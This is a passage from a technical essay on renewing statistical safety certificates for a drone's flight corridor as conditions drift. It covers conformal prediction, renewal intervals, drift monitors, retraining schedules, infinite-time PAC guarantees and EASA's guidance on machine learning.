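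With flight data alone, neither promise can protect against collisions. Either can apply to warnings if the corridor lies well inside the walls, but the distance from the corridor to the walls has to be based on physical limits.

### Auditing the assumptions

Defenders of certificates also point out that a drift bound is an explicit assumption, which others can check against past records and reject. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports such a check for robust conformal prediction, which allows for a shift up to a chosen size. In every case study, the measured total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data was much larger than the method allowed. Even data from supposedly unchanged conditions exceeded the limit. Coverage fell below its 90% target in nearly all cases.

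Some of the excess under unchanged conditions may be sampling noise, because two samples from the same distribution also differ. Still, the result supports both sides. The assumption was specific enough for the data to refute, but it was wrong even under the conditions in which the guarantee was supposed to hold.

A promise about the long-run average depends on getting feedback after each flight and having a safe action available. The operators can test both before deployment, without predicting the weather. For systems that can stop safely, these assumptions are easier to defend than an assumed drift rate.

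### Experiments

Fang compared several methods on 10,000 simulated steps with a 5% target. A linear model predicted the next value of a time series. After step 4,000 the average noise shifted by two standard deviations, and after step 7,000 one coefficient changed sign and the noise tripled. All methods refitted the model and recalibrated on recent data at every step. Because the data were simulated, Fang knew the true risk of each range. The table gives medians over 500 runs.

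| Method | Highest average risk so far | Highest average risk over the latest 500 steps | Steps with an infinite range | Width after the second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 7.9% | 27.9% | 0% | 13.2 |
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.01 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 0% before the first shift, then 2% | 14.8 |
| Fang's method for the average so far | 3.9% | not reported | 16% before the first shift, then 3% | 15.1 |
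| Fang's method for the latest 500 steps | not reported | 0.1% | 96% | 18.7 |

Over the worst 500 steps, ordinary conformal prediction had almost four times the risk of the adaptive rule, whose ranges were only 12% wider after the second shift. The adaptive rule's feedback therefore protected better even over short stretches, where a promise about the long-run average seems weakest.

Liang and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with their own method, which detects drift and then recalibrates, also over 10,000 steps. They simulated sudden jumps in the noise, a steady shift in the mean, steadily growing noise and no drift at all. The best step size for the adaptive rule differed between settings. The recalibrating method did about as well as the best-tuned adaptive rule in each setting, which suggests that recalibrating at the right moments can work as well as adjusting through feedback.

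Both experiments concern prediction ranges, and neither includes a certificate with an explicit drift bound. A more decisive test would run three controllers on one simulated drone, with the same gusts and the same option to stay on the ground. One would fly only with a current sliding-window certificate, another would combine a certificate with a CUSUM monitor, and the third would use the capped adaptive rule. The drift bound would come from an earlier record, and the storms would vary in length, strength and warning time. In some runs, the drift should exceed the bound by a factor of 2, 10 or more.

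The researchers would tune all three controllers to cancel the same share of flights, so that none looked safer just because it cancelled more. They would compare total violations, violations in the worst stretch of 500 flights, and the probability of at least one collision. If the capped rule had fewer violations in the worst stretch even when the drift bound was correct, there would be little reason to prefer certificates for recoverable losses. If certificates prevented more first collisions only when the bound was correct, the choice would depend on how often engineers get such bounds right.

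## How often a certificate has to be recomputed

Operators who keep using the same corridor while the environment drifts have a guarantee that weakens with every flight. If they assume a drift rate Δ, they can work out how fast. Let V₀ be the probability that the next flight leaves the corridor, and V_k the probability for a flight k flights later. The distributions of the two flights are at most kΔ apart in total variation, so

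V_k ≤ V₀ + kΔ.

A certificate issued at a risk level of ε₀ therefore guarantees at most ε₀ + kΔ after k further flights. If the operators accept a risk of at most ε, they have to renew the certificate within

(ε − ε₀)/Δ flights.

Using an old certificate under this age rule does not reduce confidence, because all the later bounds hold if V₀ is at most ε₀, which has probability 1 − β. Each renewal adds another β to the total failure probability that the operators have to allow for.

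### The drone's renewal interval

For Δ = 10^-4 and β = 10^-6, the lowest risk level that the drone's sliding window can certify is 7.17%. With a limit of 10%, the certificate lasts (0.10 − 0.0717)/10^-4 = 283 flights. The table shows the same calculation for other drift rates, using the best window for each.

| Drift rate Δ | Window | First certificate ε₀ | Flights until renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
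| 10^-6 | 7,600 | 0.79% | 92,100 |
| 10^-5 | 2,300 | 2.4% | 7,600 |
| 5 × 10^-5 | 990 | 5.2% | 970 |
| 10^-4 | 689 | 7.2% | 283 |
| 2 × 10^-4 | 477 | 9.96% | 2 |
| 3 × 10^-4 | 383 | 12.1% | No certificate at 10% |
| 10^-3 | 202 | 21% | No certificate at 10% |

Doubling the drift rate from 10^-4 to 2 × 10^-4 cuts the interval from 283 flights to 2, because drift both raises ε₀, the risk bound of a newly computed certificate, and makes the certificate go out of date faster. The interval reaches zero slightly above 2 × 10^-4. Beyond that point, renewing more often can't help, because even a new certificate's bound is too high. At 3 × 10^-4, the smallest β achievable with any window at a 10% risk level is about 0.002.

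The highest tolerable drift rate is roughly proportional to ε². If the operators lowered their limit from 10% to 5%, they could no longer certify anything at a drift rate of 5 × 10^-5.

### Longer life or a narrower corridor

A lower first risk level makes a certificate last longer, but the operators have to keep more space clear of obstacles. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 cm. For Δ = 10^-4, the average corridor width then depends on the window as follows.

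| Window | First certificate ε₀ | Average corridor width | Flights until renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.4% | 1.73 m | 60 |
| 500 | 7.5% | 1.82 m | 250 |
| 689 | 7.2% | 1.88 m | 283 |

Increasing the window from 300 to 500 flights adds 9 cm of width and makes the certificate last four times as long. Including another 189 flights adds 6 cm more but extends the certificate's life by only 33 flights, so a window of about 500 is better in a tight space.

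### The cheapest interval

The age rule gives the latest date for a renewal, but an earlier one may be cheaper. Suppose that a renewal costs c and a violation costs v, and that the operators renew every k flights. The guaranteed risk is on average about kΔ/2 above ε₀, so the cost per flight, apart from a constant, is

c/k + vΔk/2.

This cost is smallest at k = √(2c/(vΔ)). If a renewal costs as much as one violation and Δ = 10^-4, the cheapest interval is 141 flights. If it costs as much as four violations, the interval is 283 flights, the same as the age rule's. If a renewal costs more than that, the 10% limit determines the interval. Halving or doubling the cheapest interval raises this cost by only 25%.

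What c includes depends on the system. For the drone's corridor, the computation is trivial, and most of the work would be checking the new corridor and clearing the space. For non-convex problems, Berger and Jungers note that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of scenarios.

The formula uses the worst-case drift, so operators who know that the true risk rises more slowly can wait longer before recomputing the certificate, up to the limit of the age rule.

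Machine learning engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether to retrain an ageing model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimise the number of retrainings times their cost plus the cost of the model's errors. They assume that training one step later changes the error at any given time by at most L. If α is the cost of a retraining relative to the cost of getting every prediction in one step wrong, they prove that the cheapest schedule over T steps has at most

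T − √(α/L)

retrainings. For the drone, with α = 4, L = 10^-4 and T = 10,000, this allows 9,800 renewals, which is no help in planning.

We can get a much better limit by considering the effect of leaving out one retraining. This saves α and raises the total error by at most L times the product of the gaps before and after it. In the best schedule, the product of any two neighbouring gaps must therefore be at least α/L, which is 40,000 here. Neighbouring gaps then average at least 200 flights, so the schedule contains at most 50 retrainings. The square-root formula gives about 35.

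Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts how the current model and possible replacements will perform, without relying on either limit. It fits a simple regression to the past errors of a few earlier models, typically no more than 10 to 20, and decides whether to retrain, allowing for the forecast's uncertainty. On seven classification data sets, it consistently outperformed the existing methods they tried. But a forecast doesn't put a limit on the risk, so the drone's operators could use it only to renew the certificate earlier than the age rule requires.

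*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats the harm from keeping an old model as dependent on the queries it receives. Its algorithm retrained far less often when the mix of queries stayed fixed than when it changed. Similarly, a drone that flies only near the ground doesn't need a new certificate because high-altitude wind has changed.

### Drift per hour and drift per flight

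Suppose the weather drifts by 0.001 per hour, regardless of how often the operators fly. With 10 flights an hour, Δ is 10^-4 and the certificate lasts 28 hours. With 5 flights an hour, it lasts less than half an hour.

The certificate lasts longer when flights are more frequent, reaching 48 hours at 20 flights an hour, 76 hours at 100 and 92 hours at 1,000. Faster sampling lowers the starting risk level, ε₀, but doesn't slow the rise in risk after that. The gains shrink because even a certificate with ε₀ = 0 would reach the 10% limit after 100 hours.

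Very frequent flights are also not independent. If a gusty spell lasts ten minutes, all the flights within it meet nearly the same wind, so a thousand flights an hour provide little more evidence than six. Counting only one flight per ten minutes gives a drift rate of about 1.7 × 10^-4 and a certificate that lasts about 9 hours, but operators who count all thousand flights will believe it lasts 92 hours.

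Wear behaves differently because it depends on use. A drone that flies ten times as often wears ten times as fast, so the drift per flight stays the same. Its certificate still lasts 283 flights but expires in a tenth of the time. Flying more often also doesn't reduce the size of a sudden change, such as a heavier payload.

### Calendar, age rule or alarm

Operators can renew a certificate on fixed dates, follow the age rule, or wait for a monitor's alarm. Renewing on fixed dates is a form of the age rule that leaves the assumed drift unstated. If the drone's operators renew a 7.2% certificate every month, they assume that the environment drifts by at most 2.8 percentage points in a month, however many flights they make.

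Under gradual drift, the age rule is the safest of the three, though it often renews earlier than necessary. Suppose conditions were steady until the renewal, so the true risk at that point is about 0.3%, and all drift after it adds risk. The true risk reaches 10% after 970 flights. The age rule renews after 283, at a true risk of about 3%, because it must allow for a starting risk as high as 7.2%. A fixed calendar of one renewal every 1,000 flights renews 30 flights too late. A monitor that bets against a risk of 10% has no expected gain before flight 970, and it would typically take several hundred more flights to raise an alarm.

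With periodic drift, the simple age rule keeps adding Δ even while the environment is returning to its earlier state. If the operators know from the cycle that the distribution never moves more than 0.02 from where it was at certification, they can replace kΔ with 0.02. A 7.2% certificate then guarantees 9.2% without renewal for as long as the cycle repeats.

Recomputing a certificate on a fixed schedule can fail badly when test conditions differ from operating conditions. If a fleet makes its test flights every night but operates by day, each daily renewal produces another certificate for night air. An alarm based on daytime violations would expose this error.

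For abrupt drift, how often a certificate has to be recomputed depends on the size of the jump. In the table, the jump is assumed to come at a random moment between renewals, and the monitor has a threshold of 1,000 and uses the best bet for each jump.

| Risk after the jump | Calendar, every 1,000 flights | Age rule, every 283 flights | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 flights | 141 flights | 156 flights |
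| 50% | 500 flights | 141 flights | 14 flights |

For the smaller jump, a routine renewal happens about as early as an alarm. The renewed corridor will also be wider, since it has to contain the errors recorded since the jump. But its certificate is invalid, because most flights in the window are from before the jump and the assumed Δ was wrong.

### Combining the three

The age rule and the alarm protect against different errors, so it makes sense to use both. The age rule handles drift up to the assumed rate, and the alarm reveals when that assumption has failed. A fallback controller takes over until there is a new certificate. For the drone, the procedure would be:

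1. Renew after at most 283 flights.
2. Between renewals, bet against the risk level that the certificate currently allows, ε₀ + kΔ, instead of the final limit of 10%. Ville's inequality still applies when this level changes with every flight.
3. When the alarm sounds, switch to the fallback and collect new flights under the new conditions.
4. Revise Δ before issuing another certificate.

The second step makes the monitor faster. If the risk jumps to 20% just after a renewal, the monitor raises the alarm after about 90 flights, compared with 156 for a bet against 10%.

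The operators may need the fallback for a long time. At Δ = 10^-4, a new 10% certificate requires about 270 flights made after the alarm, and with only that many it would expire at once. With 300, it would last for another 60 flights. If these flights show that the drift rate is now 3 × 10^-4, the operators can't certify the corridor at 10%. They would have to accept a higher risk, find a source of more frequent independent samples, or redesign the controller.

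*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar combination for classifiers whose correct labels arrive late. The system draws a random sample of recent predictions, obtains their labels and computes an upper bound on the recent error rate. While the bound is below a set limit, the system keeps predicting and makes only corrections that need few resources. When the bound exceeds the limit, the system stops answering or hands cases to a fallback, and prepares to restore an older model or retrain. It must wait a minimum time between retrainings, and the fallback also handles cases during that wait.

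In the reported experiments on two image data sets and a synthetic stream, the method had almost no safety violations with moderate overhead, and it did better than alarms alone or scheduled retraining. Random sampling makes the bound valid under any drift, but only for the average error over a past window, not for the next prediction.

### Certificates meant never to expire

The fallback shouldn't need regular renewal. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows how finitely many samples can support a guarantee for all future time. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to the same two layers of probability as in scenario certificates. The method assumes that engineers know the equations of motion and a bounded set D containing all possible disturbances. It also assumes that the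 disturbances are independent and come from one unknown, fixed distribution.

The guarantee relies on a robust invariant set, a region that no sequence of disturbances from D can make the system leave. Wu and colleagues prove that the safe region contains such a set whenever the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one state.

1. For each state, take the probability of staying safe forever. Collect the states where this probability reaches its maximum, m.
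2. At such a state, m is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states. None of these exceeds m, so almost all of them must equal m. The system therefore stays within the collected set with probability one.
3. Suppose that some disturbance in D could still push the system out. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Wu and colleagues assume that every neighbourhood in D has positive probability, so this would contradict step 2.

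If there is no invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. A drone in gusts of unlimited strength, for example, will eventually leave any corridor.

Engineers can compute an invariant set from the equations and D without any samples, but it may be small. Wu and colleagues therefore use a scenario program to certify a larger region, from which the system probably reaches the invariant set. The program looks for a function of the state that grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at each step outside the invariant set. Because the function is bounded there, the system has to arrive within some number of steps K if no step fails. Each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, so the system arrives, and then stays safe forever, with probability at least

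(1 − ε)^K.

In the first example, the largest possible invariant set covers 10% of the safe region. With ε = 3% and 1,528 samples, the method certified a region covering 87% of the safe region, with 99.9% confidence. The guaranteed probability is 97% for states one step away, 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. An earlier method for finite horizons covered almost the whole safe region, but its guarantee falls by 3% with every step of operation and is below 5% after 100 steps.

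Lowering ε from 15% to 3% raised the number of samples from 306 to 1,528 and the computing time from 21 to 179 seconds. It also reduced the largest region the method could certify, so here too a stricter guarantee leaves the controller less freedom.

Drift affects the two parts of this certificate differently. The invariant set's guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances from D, so it remains valid as long as the disturbances stay within D and the equations stay correct. In one of the paper's examples, Wu and colleagues changed the distribution without changing D. The invariant set stayed the same, but the larger region changed because its guarantee depends on how likely the disturbances are.

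That part weakens over time by the same rule as a scenario certificate. If the distribution drifts by 10^-4 per step and the system starts 500 steps after the sampling, the total variation inequality lowers the guaranteed success probability of each step from 97% to about 92%. For a state five steps from the invariant set, the guarantee then falls from about 86% to about 66%.

For the drone, this suggests a fallback that stays within an invariant set computed from assumed physical limits on gusts and motor power. The guarantee lasts until a stronger gust or a cracked propeller violates those assumptions. A wider disturbance set D makes this less likely, but it also shrinks the invariant set and may leave none.

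### What aviation rules require

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, doesn't set a renewal interval in its machine learning guidance on continuous safety assessment. It asks applicants to decide which operating data to record, partly to check for distribution shift. They also have to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. One method EASA anticipates is updating the original safety assessment with data from service. An applicant could use the age rule to justify an evaluation period, then use the recorded data to test the assumed drift rate.

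Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a three-month consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and plans a second proposal for 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework will at first prevent continuous learning in safety-related systems. A frozen controller like the drone's seems compatible with that restriction, but an automatically renewed corridor is a less clear case, because new data changes the controller's permitted operating limits without changing the controller itself.
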